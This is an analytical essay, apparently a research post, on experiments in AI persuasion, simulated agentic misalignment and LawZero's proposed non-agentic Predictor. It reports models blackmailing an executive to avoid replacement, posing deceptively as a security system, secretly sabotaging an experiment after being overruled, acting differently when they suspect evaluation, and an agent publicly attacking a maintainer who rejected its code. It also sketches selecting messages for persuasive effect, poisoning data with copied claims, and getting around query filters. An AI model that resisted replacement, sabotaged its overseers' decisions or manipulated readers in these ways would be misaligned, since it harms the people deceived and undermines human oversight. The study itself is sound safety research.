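| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, within chance | +4.9 |
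| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-future gains will come more from prompting and later training than from larger models. This conclusion about further gains is compatible with a large role for pretraining. Among the models the researchers gave the same chat training, the largest had about 5,000 times the compute of the smallest. At 1.8 points per tenfold increase, that difference comes to nearly 7 points, more than any other row in the table. But larger models may just be better at following an instruction to persuade, so the 1.8-point slope doesn't measure how well they represent persuaders.

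The two rows on the Llama models bear most directly on the difference between producing persuasive text and pursuing a change in the reader's beliefs. Training on persuasive conversations taught the model to imitate successful persuaders by predicting what they had written. It became no more persuasive, though more of its claims were accurate. Selecting replies by their predicted effect did help. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the reader's mind, had the first model generate at least 12 replies, and sent the one with the best predicted effect. This is the same kind of selection as choosing the most confident forum post, except that the criterion is the predicted change in the reader's belief. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.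 The model that wrote the replies acquired no new goal, but the system around it now selected replies for their effect on the reader's beliefs, which makes that system goal-directed by the definition that Fornasiere and colleagues use.

Personalization, which meant giving models information about the participant such as age, politics and reasons for the original opinion, increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

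Overall, 19% of those claims were inaccurate, but the share rose to 30% in the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason the models persuade. When told to use made-up facts, the largest Llama model made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### Comparing models with skilled people

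*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They voted on the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The researchers instructed the models to argue with information, which had worked best in 2025. Effects are in points on the same 0–100 scale, relative to a non-political chat.

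| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching showed the debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was within chance.

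The advantage apparently came from volume. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to a debater's speed and length, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

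The models were also better at persuading people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The sums were small, and the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation.

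When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new decision about donating. One conversation therefore seems unlikely to change someone's views permanently. A system with a memory could have many conversations with the same person, but these experiments did not test whether the effects would add up.

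None of these results measures manipulation itself, because arguing with accurate facts is rational persuasion, even in messages of 294 words. But participants were very bad at noticing when the facts were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. These experiments therefore support the last step in the argument from speaker models to harm, which is that many readers will not recognize a manipulator's false claims if a model prints them. They provide little evidence about how often an ordinary prompt selects a manipulator, because the researchers asked every model to persuade.

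### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would act against people without being told to. In the test, 16 released models played Alex, an AI that oversees a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. According to the emails, an executive called Kyle was having an affair and was about to replace Alex with a model that had the opposite goals. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, GPT-4o 15% and Llama 4 Maverick not at all. No model blackmailed anyone in a version without the threat or the conflict of goals, so information about the affair did not lead to blackmail on its own.

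Blackmail is closer to coercion than to manipulation, since the victim understands what is happening. But some runs did involve deception. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security system when it wrote to Kyle's wife about the affair, and it cited a company policy that didn't exist.

The obvious objection is that the models were completing a story, and that the 96% reflects how strongly the researchers' scenario suggested the ending. A secret affair, a shutdown at five o'clock and colleagues who can't be reached all point to the same outcome. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues predicted that a suitable prompt would make a chatbot play an AI that attacks humans to protect itself, because science fiction has many such characters. Anthropic acknowledges that it repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behavior more likely in two Claude models, and that it deliberately closed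 off the harmless alternatives. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a test in which Wyatt Walls traced the self-preservation to a single line of the instructions, about Alex's ability to continue pursuing its goals.

### Testing the story explanation

In a test that bears on the objection, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. The model wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs, and blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those. It wrote that the situation was an evaluation in 64.8% of runs, and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. If the model had only been supplying the ending of a thriller, recognizing the setting as artificial should not have made it less likely to blackmail him.

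This evidence is weaker than it looks because the runs weren't randomly assigned to "real" or "evaluation". The model's remark that the situation is real becomes part of the text and may make a ruthless Alex more likely, just as "trust me" made a manipulator more likely on the forum. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its actions. Raising the question of whether the situation was real had a large effect. Even if every run in which the model reached no conclusion ended in blackmail, the overall blackmail rate would be about 30%, compared with 86% and 96% in the two main versions of the scenario.

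The differences between models seem to me better evidence against a pure story explanation.

The same prompt led to blackmail in anywhere from 0% to 96% of runs, depending on the model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same developer, differed by 65 percentage points. If the plot alone decided the ending, good predictors of text should agree on it, so something else, most likely the models' later training, affects which version of Alex they produce. This doesn't rule out role play, since training can change which character a model tends to play.

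*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with newer models and notes that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In one scenario, an AI research assistant had objected to an experiment and its colleagues had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 did so in one, while ten other models never did in 200 runs. In 12 of its runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. The large gap in Claude Opus 4's behavior did not reappear, but Lynch and colleagues point out that with so few runs the comparison is weak evidence either way.

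Another of their scenarios looks very much like a mixture of characters, because a single network acted as an accomplice, an objector and an informer in nearly the same situation. A company founder asks GPT-5.5 to help him close the business, and the files suggest that he has paid himself $35,000 without telling the investors. In one run, the model wrote an investor a friendly explanation that left out the payment. In another, it refused to send the investors the misleading figure. In a third, it helped the founder and later warned the investors without telling him. A second AI system played the other parts and could vary them, so chance alone may not explain the differences.

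Even if the story explanation is correct, it is only partly reassuring. As thezvi replies, people will routinely give models instructions like these. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behavior outside simulations, but Lynch and colleagues describe a later case. After a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected a code change from an autonomous AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent attacked a real person, although it may have been playing a wronged programmer, a familiar character on the internet.

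### Prediction without reward training

Every model Anthropic tested was a released product, so the results can't show how much of the behavior comes from predicting human text and how much from later training. Only tests on models without reward training can isolate the effect of predicting human text.

The persuasion experiments from 2025 come fairly close. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their "base" versions of the open models on 100,000 example conversations, so these were not raw pretrained networks. But that training also consisted of predicting text, with no reward for pleasing or persuading anyone. The small Llama model still shifted opinions by about 6 points. Training on prediction is apparently enough for a model to produce text that changes real people's opinions when someone asks for it. However, the example conversations came from UltraChat, a dataset generated by a ChatGPT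 model, so the models may have picked up some effects of reward training by imitation.

The closest evidence on bad conduct that nobody requested comes from an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who questioned their networks before any assistant training. The networks made misaligned choices less often when the researchers filtered discussion of AI out of the training text, so the text alone affected those choices, but the networks had no reader to influence.

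A more direct test would be to give Alex's emails to both a raw network and the assistant made from it. If the story itself produces the blackmail, the raw network should write it about as often as the assistant does. One difficulty is that a raw network won't necessarily continue as Alex. It might write another email from Kyle or a journalist's account of the affair, so the researchers would have to count only the continuations in which Alex decides what to do.

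## How posterior answering separates a claim from its speaker

LawZero's proposed system would produce a probability, whereas the models in the persuasion and blackmail experiments produced text in somebody's voice. Bengio and colleagues described its method in July 2026. A program first rewrites the training text so that every record in it is true. A network then learns from these records to estimate the probability of statements about the world. When a user submits a statement, the system returns the network's estimate unless a guardrail withholds it.

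### Rewriting text as true records

The system works only with statements that are either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it. Attributing a false claim to the person who made it also produces a true statement. For example, Fornasiere and colleagues point out that Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it does not.

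Contextualization rewrites data to separate verified facts from communication acts. A record counts as a verified fact if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Every other record becomes a communication act, which records what a named source said, where and when, without asserting that it is true. A sales page that reads "This medicine is safe" becomes the record "The seller's website stated on 3 March 2026: This medicine is safe." The number of patients who suffered liver damage in a trial can enter the data as a fact.

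Factual syntax marks statements about the world itself, whether they are verified facts or unchecked hypotheses. The system can therefore consider "This medicine is safe" as an open question about the medicine, even if the data contain only people's claims about it.

The distinction between facts and claims matters because the system treats recorded facts as certain. Suppose a trial goes well with probability 0.8 if a medicine is safe and 0.2 if it isn't. Starting from even odds, a verified good result raises the probability of safety to 80%. Now suppose the only report comes from the seller, who always announces a good result when the trial went well and does so half the time when it went badly. The seller would announce a good result with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 for a safe medicine and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 for an unsafe one, so the announcement raises the probability of safety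 only to 60%. A program that recorded the announcement as a verified result would overestimate that probability by 20 percentage points.

LawZero's examples differ on where to draw the line between facts and communication acts. In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio counted even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. But the 2026 paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Neither is a direct measurement or a proof. Few people would object to treating these two as facts, but someone has to decide which scientific conclusions are settled enough to count, and people may disagree about whether the conclusions about a new medicine are.

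### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns a probability, $Q(y \mid x)$, which should approximate the posterior probability of $y$ given $x$ and the training data. It keeps no memory between queries.

The Explainer is a second trained model. It proposes latent statements that might help to explain or predict the one in the query, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. If the query is whether a regulator will withdraw a medicine, the Explainer might propose "This medicine is safe". The system can then average over both possibilities:

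$$Q(\text{withdrawn}) = Q(\text{safe}) \times Q(\text{withdrawn} \mid \text{safe}) + Q(\text{unsafe}) \times Q(\text{withdrawn} \mid \text{unsafe})$$

If the medicine has a 21% chance of being safe, and regulators withdraw 5% of safe medicines and 60% of unsafe ones, the probability that they withdraw this one is about 0.48. A harder question would need a set of latent statements, perhaps in a chain like the steps of a proof, and the system would average over several sets. Bengio and colleagues expect this slower method to give more coherent answers than the Predictor's direct estimates, which they compare to quick intuitions.

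Fornasiere and colleagues call the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because it will evaluate the generator's arguments, some of which may be misleading or self-serving.

The Explainer is also needed during training. The data record what the seller wrote but not whether the medicine is safe, so a network that only learned to predict the records might never estimate the medicine's safety. Requirement 4.6 of the 2026 paper is meant to prevent this. Whenever a record shows that someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the latent variables that explain the record. It can add others, such as the seller's wish to make a sale.

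The Predictor must then estimate how likely the medicine is to be safe, how likely the seller is to write "safe" if it is, and how likely the seller is to write "safe" if it isn't. Suppose its estimates are 0.5, 0.95 and 0.90, respectively. Together they imply a probability of 0.925 that the seller writes "safe". If the Predictor gives 0.8 when it estimates this probability directly, its answers contradict each other, and training should correct them.

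The Predictor's estimates can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. If it swapped the 0.95 and the 0.90, the estimates would still imply 0.925, but they would describe a seller who praises unsafe medicines more often than safe ones. Only other records, such as trials, can show which version is right. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a training objective that reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior, but they do not commit to a formula for it.

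### An unsafe medicine that most texts call safe

A corpus might contain 1,000 texts about a medicine. Of these, 900 are website reprints of a seller's press release that says "This medicine is safe." Another 99 say "This medicine is expensive." The last is the verified record of a trial that went badly.

Before reading any of this, the Predictor gives even odds that the medicine is safe. (To make this a definite statement, "safe" could mean that the medicine causes serious liver damage in fewer than one patient in 10,000.) The seller calls a safe medicine safe with a probability of 0.95, and an unsafe one with a probability of 0.90. A trial goes badly with a probability of 0.2 if the medicine is safe and 0.8 if it isn't. If the seller's claim and the trial result are independent once we know whether the medicine is safe, Bayes' rule gives

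$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{claim, trial})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{claim, trial})} = \frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 0.264$$

Odds of 0.264 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.264/1.264, or about 21%. A user who submits "This medicine is safe" in factual syntax should get 0.21. A next-token predictor trained on the raw texts would continue "This medicine is" with "safe" about 90% of the time, because 900 of the 999 sentences that begin that way continue with "safe".

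The 0.90 reflects the seller's motive. He wants a sale, so he would probably call the medicine safe even if it wasn't, which makes his claim weak evidence. It raises the probability that the medicine is safe from 20%, based on the trial alone, to about 21%. If the same claim came from a pharmacist who calls unsafe medicines safe only 10% of the time, the probability would be 70%.

Evidence that a seller will praise anything makes a next-token predictor assign a higher probability to "safe" as his next word. In the posterior calculation, the same evidence moves his likelihood ratio (the probability that he says "safe" if the product is safe, divided by the probability that he says it if the product is unsafe) closer to 1, so his claim has less effect on the answer.

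The Predictor can also estimate what the seller will say. Its probability for the statement "The next seller to write about this medicine will call it safe" is 0.21 × 0.95 + 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.91. Bengio acknowledged in his talk that someone who asks what a person would say gets roughly what a language model would give. The protection therefore depends on asking in factual syntax. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only queries in that syntax and excluding questions about how agents would behave.

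### Copied claims and independent ones

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of text claiming that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on it would tend to repeat the claim, and every additional page would make the problem harder to fix. They argue that with contextualized data, each page would give the system more information about the people who make the claim without necessarily making the claim more probable.

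They are right that it need not, and the probability of several claims together shows why. If $a_1, \ldots, a_k$ are $k$ pages that all call the medicine safe, their combined effect on the odds is

$$\frac{P(a_1 \mid \text{safe})}{P(a_1 \mid \text{unsafe})} \times \prod_{i=2}^{k} \frac{P(a_i \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}, \text{safe})}{P(a_i \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}, \text{unsafe})}$$

Once the press release exists, a website that reprints it will describe the medicine as safe whether or not it is. Every factor after the first is therefore 1, so the 900 pages count as one claim and the seller's ratio of 0.95/0.90 appears only once in the medicine calculation.

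A system that treated the pages as 900 independent judgments would multiply the odds by this ratio 900 times, a factor of more than $10^{21}$, and would be practically certain that the medicine is safe. Just 26 copies would be enough to outweigh the bad trial.

Usually, nobody knows for certain whether the pages are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance, whether or not the medicine is safe, that its manufacturer runs a campaign in which every seller says "safe". Otherwise, the sellers write independently. The table gives the probability that the medicine is safe, given the bad trial and the number of pages, all of which say "safe".

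| Pages that say "safe" | Treated as independent | Treated as copies of one page | With a 10% chance of a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 10 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 27 | 52% | 21% | 35% |
| 100 | 98% | 21% | 21% |

In the last column, repetition supports the claim at first and then stops supporting it. Even if the medicine is safe, 100 independent sellers would all say so only about 0.6% of the time. A campaign explains such complete agreement much better, and a campaign is not evidence about the medicine.

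The exact posterior would get this right if the prior included theories about copying, and the 2026 framework allows a theory to make one page a cause of another. The source, venue and date in each record would help detect copies. But a trained Predictor only approximates the posterior, and the paper does not separately discuss sources that copy each other. Requirement 4.6 puts "This medicine is safe" on the Explainer's list, but not "These pages all reprint one press release". If the Explainer never proposes the second statement, and the Predictor's own estimates don't allow for copying, the averaged answer could be close to the 98% in the table.

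This is a problem for the argument that only the estimator has to be neutral. The Predictor can evaluate a misleading proposal fairly, but that doesn't help if a necessary proposal was never made. Someone who wanted to sell the medicine could exploit this by publishing many versions of the same claim under different names. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to give some protection against such poisoned data, because the claim still has to compete with other explanations of why people made it. But their formal arguments assume that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect.

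### Whether facts explain more than habits of speech

The Explainer has to propose the truth of each claim as a variable, but that variable may not explain much. The Predictor could learn that a claim's truth makes almost no difference to whether people write it, and attribute everything they write to their habits and motives. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, facts about the world will typically have a central role in the theories that hold most of the posterior probability.

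Their main reason is that the state of the world usually affects what people believe, which in turn affects what they write. A theory that includes the facts should therefore predict the writing better than one that starts from the writing. One fact can also explain many records that otherwise have little in common. If a medicine damages the liver, that explains laboratory measurements, doctors' warnings and patients' complaints in several languages. Facts also constrain each other, since contradictory claims cannot both be true even when it is true that people made them.

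Another reason is that people use the same words to name a fact and to make claims about it, so a network saves capacity by learning one meaning for both uses. If it gave "safe" a different, hidden meaning in factual syntax, it would have to store that meaning separately and still fit paraphrases, translations and measurements.

These arguments are about compression, so the possible saving can be measured in bits. Suppose that 100 doctors report independently on a medicine that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reports harm with a probability of 0.8 if it is unsafe and 0.1 if it is safe. A theory with no variable for safety gives each report of harm a probability of 0.45 and needs an average of 0.99 bits to encode each report. A theory with that variable needs an average of 0.60 bits per report once its value is known. Over 100 reports this saves about 40 bits, minus at most one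 bit for inferring whether the medicine is safe. Since every extra bit of description halves a theory's prior, a theory could use up to 38 bits to describe the safety variable and still be more probable, given the reports, than the theory without it.

For sellers, by contrast, knowing the truth saves only 0.0066 bits per page, because they say "safe" with a probability of 0.95 or 0.90 depending on the truth. Even across 100 independent sellers, it would save at most 0.66 bits, too little to offset one extra bit of description. A variable for the seller's motive would predict what he writes far better. The compression argument is therefore strong where many independent people respond to the truth, but weak where nearly everyone writes to produce an effect. Trials and doctors' reports can make the safety variable worthwhile for the whole corpus, and the Predictor can then use it for sellers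 too. If only interested parties have written about a subject, there may be little reason to favor the factual variable.

Bengio and colleagues describe the dominance of facts as an unproven premise that experiments must check. For example, a variable for what most doctors believe might also compress the doctors' reports, and a statement in factual syntax could then express that belief instead of a fact.

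### From the 2025 proposal to an unfinished system

The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI had already set the goal of estimating whether claims are true. In his talk that November, Bengio described a way to do this, which he called a "truthification pipeline", the forerunner of contextualization. He presented "X is true" as one possible cause of the record that someone wrote X. Few records are certain enough to be written in factual syntax, so a system trained only on those would get little practice with that syntax. Bengio's solution was to make the system judge every claim it reads.

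The 2026 paper made that option Requirement 4.6 and formally defined the Predictor and Explainer. When a listener asked Bengio in 2025 which part of the plan might prove hardest, he named the risk that a latent statement comes to mean something different from its wording. He had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the statements still have the meaning an ordinary language model assigns to them.

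Most of the system does not exist yet. The 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. The algorithm would have to identify who is making each claim, on pages that are often anonymous or quote other people, and decide which records should get factual syntax. A language model could do some of this, but its mistakes could enter the data as verified facts. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors and recommend checking suspicious records and withholding answers more often when the stakes are high.

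They also rule out starting from a pretrained language model, because their safety argument relies on the Predictor learning what statements mean from contextualized data. LawZero would therefore have to rewrite an enormous corpus and train a new network on it. The paper does allow a cheaper experiment, fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective. The results could be evidence about the approach's safety and accuracy, although the finished system would not be built that way.

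The paper reports no trained system, and no results from one appear to be public. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions. Later that July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that the C$300 million will pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as being built.

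*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports the closest outside test so far. It examined whether seven existing language models give consistent probabilities when they must infer something the text doesn't state. In some items, up to three sources report on a claim, and the prompt gives how often each source was right in the past. The model must estimate the probability of the claim, the probability that one source is careful, and the probability of the claim if that source is careful and if it is careless. Each question goes to the model separately. A consistent model's direct estimate for the claim equals the weighted average over the two kinds of source, as in the calculation about withdrawing a medicine.

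The direct and averaged answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with a gap of 0.37 in log-odds, or about nine percentage points for probabilities near 50%. All seven models were nearly consistent on invented problems that stated every number. The largest gaps came when the records used words such as "usually" and the claim combined several linked parts. Real web pages are more like these verbal records, so the good results on numerical problems are weak evidence of how well a Predictor would handle them.

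For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the averaged answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer on 64% of the items where the two differed most. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the averaged answers had larger errors than the direct ones. An Explainer would therefore improve the answers of some of these models and worsen those of others, although none of them had the training that LawZero proposes.

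Consistent answers can also be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its averaged ones by 0.08 in log-odds, but from the true probabilities by 0.34. Some of that error was unavoidable, because a word like "usually" does not specify an exact probability. Still, Potash found that larger gaps between the direct and averaged answers went with larger errors in every model. A user could therefore treat a large gap as a sign that a probability is unreliable, even when nobody knows the true one.

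## What posterior answering still has to know about speakers

The Predictor arrived at 21% for the unsafe medicine because it had an estimate of how readily the seller would praise a bad product. A system that reports probabilities therefore needs speaker models at least as much as one that continues text. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and want a Predictor that forecasts other people's lies and plans but has no plans of its own. However, good forecasts of how people deceive and who will believe them would also help anyone who wants to deceive.

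### Motive, competence and deceit

How far a claim should move the answer depends on who made it. Let $a$ be the chance that a speaker's private opinion of a medicine is right, and $h$ the chance that he reports that opinion. The rest of the time, he says whatever suits him. If praise suits him, then

$$P(\text{says safe} \mid \text{safe}) = ha + (1-h)$$
$$P(\text{says safe} \mid \text{unsafe}) = h(1-a) + (1-h)$$

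The table applies this to four invented speakers, each time starting from even odds that the medicine is safe. The last two columns give the probability that it is safe after the speaker calls it safe or unsafe.

| Speaker | $h$ | $a$ | What suits him | After "safe" | After "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 0.9 | 0.9 | "safe" | 83% | 10% |
| Seller | 0.1 | 0.9 | "safe" | 52% | 10% |
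| Rival seller | 0.1 | 0.9 | "unsafe" | 90% | 48% |
| Neighbor who guesses | 0.9 | 0.5 | "safe" | 50% | 50% |

The seller's praise for his own product is nearly worthless as evidence, but his warning about it is as informative as one from the pharmacist. The neighbor is as honest as the pharmacist but doesn't know enough to tell us anything. A Predictor with no estimate of the speakers' motives or competence would have to give all four statements the same weight.

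Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to judge reliability from the source named in each record, but the records never show $h$ itself. They treat people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the Predictor can only infer how probable they are. It also uses the facts to make inferences about the speaker. If $h$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.9 for someone who called the medicine safe, and reliable trials then show it to be unsafe, the chance that he was reporting his real opinion falls from 50% to 9%.

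Two numbers are not enough to describe skilled deceit. A seller who expects distrust may admit that his medicine causes headaches so that readers will believe what he says about the liver. A Predictor that treated every admission as a sign of honesty would be misled. To discount the admission correctly, it has to estimate what the seller expects readers to conclude from it.

Posterior answering may require more knowledge of deceit than next-token prediction does. If a lie reads exactly like the truth, recognizing it doesn't help a next-token predictor predict that text. LawZero's Predictor would still be trained to estimate whether the claim is true, so it matters how often such sources lie. This knowledge is also easier to look up, because the Predictor can assign a probability to a statement such as "The seller knew that the medicine was unsafe."

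### Recovering the next word

Claim 4.9 of the 2026 paper holds that the Predictor's answers contain, in principle, everything a language model's predictions do. Let $c$ be the text of a seller's message so far and $t$ a possible next token. Take every message that begins with $c$ followed by $t$, form the statement "the seller wrote this message" for each, and join all these statements with "or". The long statement that results is true exactly when $t$ comes next, so

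$$P(t \mid c) = Q(\text{the message begins with } ct \mid \text{the message begins with } c)$$

A program that makes this query for every token in the vocabulary gets the probabilities a language model would give, and can generate text from them in the usual way. It can use fewer queries by repeatedly halving the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, it reaches a single token in about 17 queries, so a 200-token message takes about 3,400.

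Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor trained on contextualized text should lose none of a language model's expressive power, because contextualization adds labels to text without removing information. They label this a claim because the argument is informal, and they have not tested it. It also applies only to a Predictor that approximates its target well, and one that doesn't might write badly.

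The claim matters for safety because it means someone can still get the salesman's words from the Predictor. It also shows that returning only numbers is not much of a safeguard, since a language model's network returns only numbers too. A suggestive prompt is enough to get the salesman's words from a base model, but with the Predictor someone has to write a program that asks thousands of questions about what a seller would write, and a filter can recognize and refuse those questions.

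### Ranking messages by their predicted effect

A program can also recreate a persuader without asking what any persuader would write. "This message would change this voter's mind" is a true-or-false statement about the world, and it fits factual syntax. The program takes 1,000 messages from an ordinary language model, asks the Predictor how likely each one is to change the voter's mind, and sends the one with the highest probability. When the voter replies, the program adds his reply to the context and repeats the procedure, and the Predictor can answer every question honestly.

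How well this works depends on the number of candidates and the quality of the predictions. If the messages' true effects and the Predictor's estimates follow a joint normal distribution, the expected effect of the chosen message is

$$\mu + r\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the effects, $r$ the correlation between estimates and true effects, and $m_n$ the expected largest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 candidates $m_n$ is about 1.6, and for 1,000 it is about 3.2. Suppose that an average message has a 5% chance of changing the voter's mind, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Perfect predictions would raise that to 11.5% with 1,000 candidates, and predictions with a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to about 8.2%. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, this kind of selection made a small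 model noticeably more persuasive with as few as 12 candidates per reply. A more accurate Predictor would make the method stronger.

The candidate messages don't need a manipulative author. A polite assistant could write all of them, and some would still happen to frighten or mislead the voter more than others. If frightening messages work, the ranking selects them. The same Predictor could also check that a message contains nothing misleading, but only if the programmer included that requirement.

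The goal is now in the line of code that sorts the messages. LawZero intends something like this, and wants any agency to be in code that people can inspect rather than hidden in a network's weights. The 2026 paper calls the code around the Predictor the Scaffold. It acknowledges that a Scaffold may also call an untrusted agent, so that the whole system acts as an agent even though the Predictor does not. It requires explicit, audited criteria to govern every choice the Scaffold makes.

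That helps an auditor, because a line such as "sort by the probability that the voter changes his mind" is much easier to find than a preference spread over billions of parameters. An engineer can delete the line without retraining anything, and the Predictor will not try to put it back if it is as disinterested as its designers intend. But the requirement applies only to the developer's own code. A campaign that has paid for access can write the same line on its own computer, where no auditor will read it, and the paper explicitly excludes deliberate misuse by people from its scope. Some harmful criteria also look harmless in an audit. For example, a program that ranks explanations by whether the patient will find them reassuring will select flattery and false comfort.

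### The Explainer's choice of facts

The Explainer writes statements that the system can show to the user alongside the probability. Because the Predictor checks these statements, Fornasiere and colleagues accept that some will be misleading. They compare this arrangement to a long tradition in computer science of pairing a powerful but untrusted prover with a limited but trustworthy verifier.

A false step in an argument should get a low probability. Bengio and colleagues also expect steps that don't support the conclusion to show up as inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes.

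Neither check catches a misleading selection of true statements. For example, there might be five established facts about a medicine. Three favorable ones are each twice as likely if the medicine is safe, and the other two are each six times as likely if it is unsafe. If we start from even odds and treat the facts as independent, all five together give odds of safety of $2^3/6^2 \approx 0.22$, or a probability of 18%. The three favorable facts alone give odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. If the Explainer lists only those three, each one passes with a probability near 1, and the list contains no inconsistency.

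An exact Predictor would still answer 18%, because all five facts are already in its data and repeating three of them adds no evidence. In symbols, if $P_n(z) = 1$, then $P_n(y \mid z) = P_n(y)$. A trained network only approximates this, and might give too much weight to what the Explainer has just shown it. The user, by contrast, may know nothing about the medicine beyond the three facts on his screen. He might notice that 18% fits badly with three good reasons, which would be a useful warning, or he might decide that the machine is being overcautious.

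A verifier can check the steps of a proof and ignore everything the prover left out, because a valid proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true. The comparison with provers fails for evidence, because one omitted trial can reverse the conclusion. To catch the omission, the system would have to evaluate the explanation as a whole. It could, for example, estimate the probability of "A patient who reads only these statements will overestimate the medicine's safety," but this requires a model of the patient.

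The Explainer's task is to find statements that help explain the query, which gives it no obvious reason to favor statements that persuade readers. Its list could still be slanted because it picked up habits of argument from people, or because a user ran it many times and published the list he liked best.

### Restricting what the public may ask

Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that it may be enough to limit a public version to factual syntax and bar questions about how agents would behave. A second copy of the system would screen out such questions, along with any whose answers were likely to cause significant harm. Their example of a forbidden question is what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD.

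The ban on questions about agents is the main protection against persuasion. It excludes "The seller's message continues with *safe*" and also the question about the voter's mind, which factual syntax alone would allow. Its weakness is that people affect nearly everything worth asking about. A campaign that can't ask about one voter might ask whether turnout in a district will exceed 60% if a certain leaflet goes out. That question names no one, but the campaign could use it to rank leaflets just as well.

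A filter strict enough to stop this would also stop a lot of legitimate questions. Fornasiere and colleagues propose using the system to estimate whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions, for example, and the answer depends on what drivers, firms and governments do in response. The filter would allow questions about whether a spacecraft will reach orbit, but it would block most questions in economics, public health and politics. Applied strictly, it would also prevent a patient from asking whether the seller is lying to him. He would lose a defense against manipulation because others could use the same knowledge to manipulate people.

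LawZero could give vetted users wider access, and it expects that access will need to be restricted and regulated in any case. The protection would then depend on choosing those users well.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

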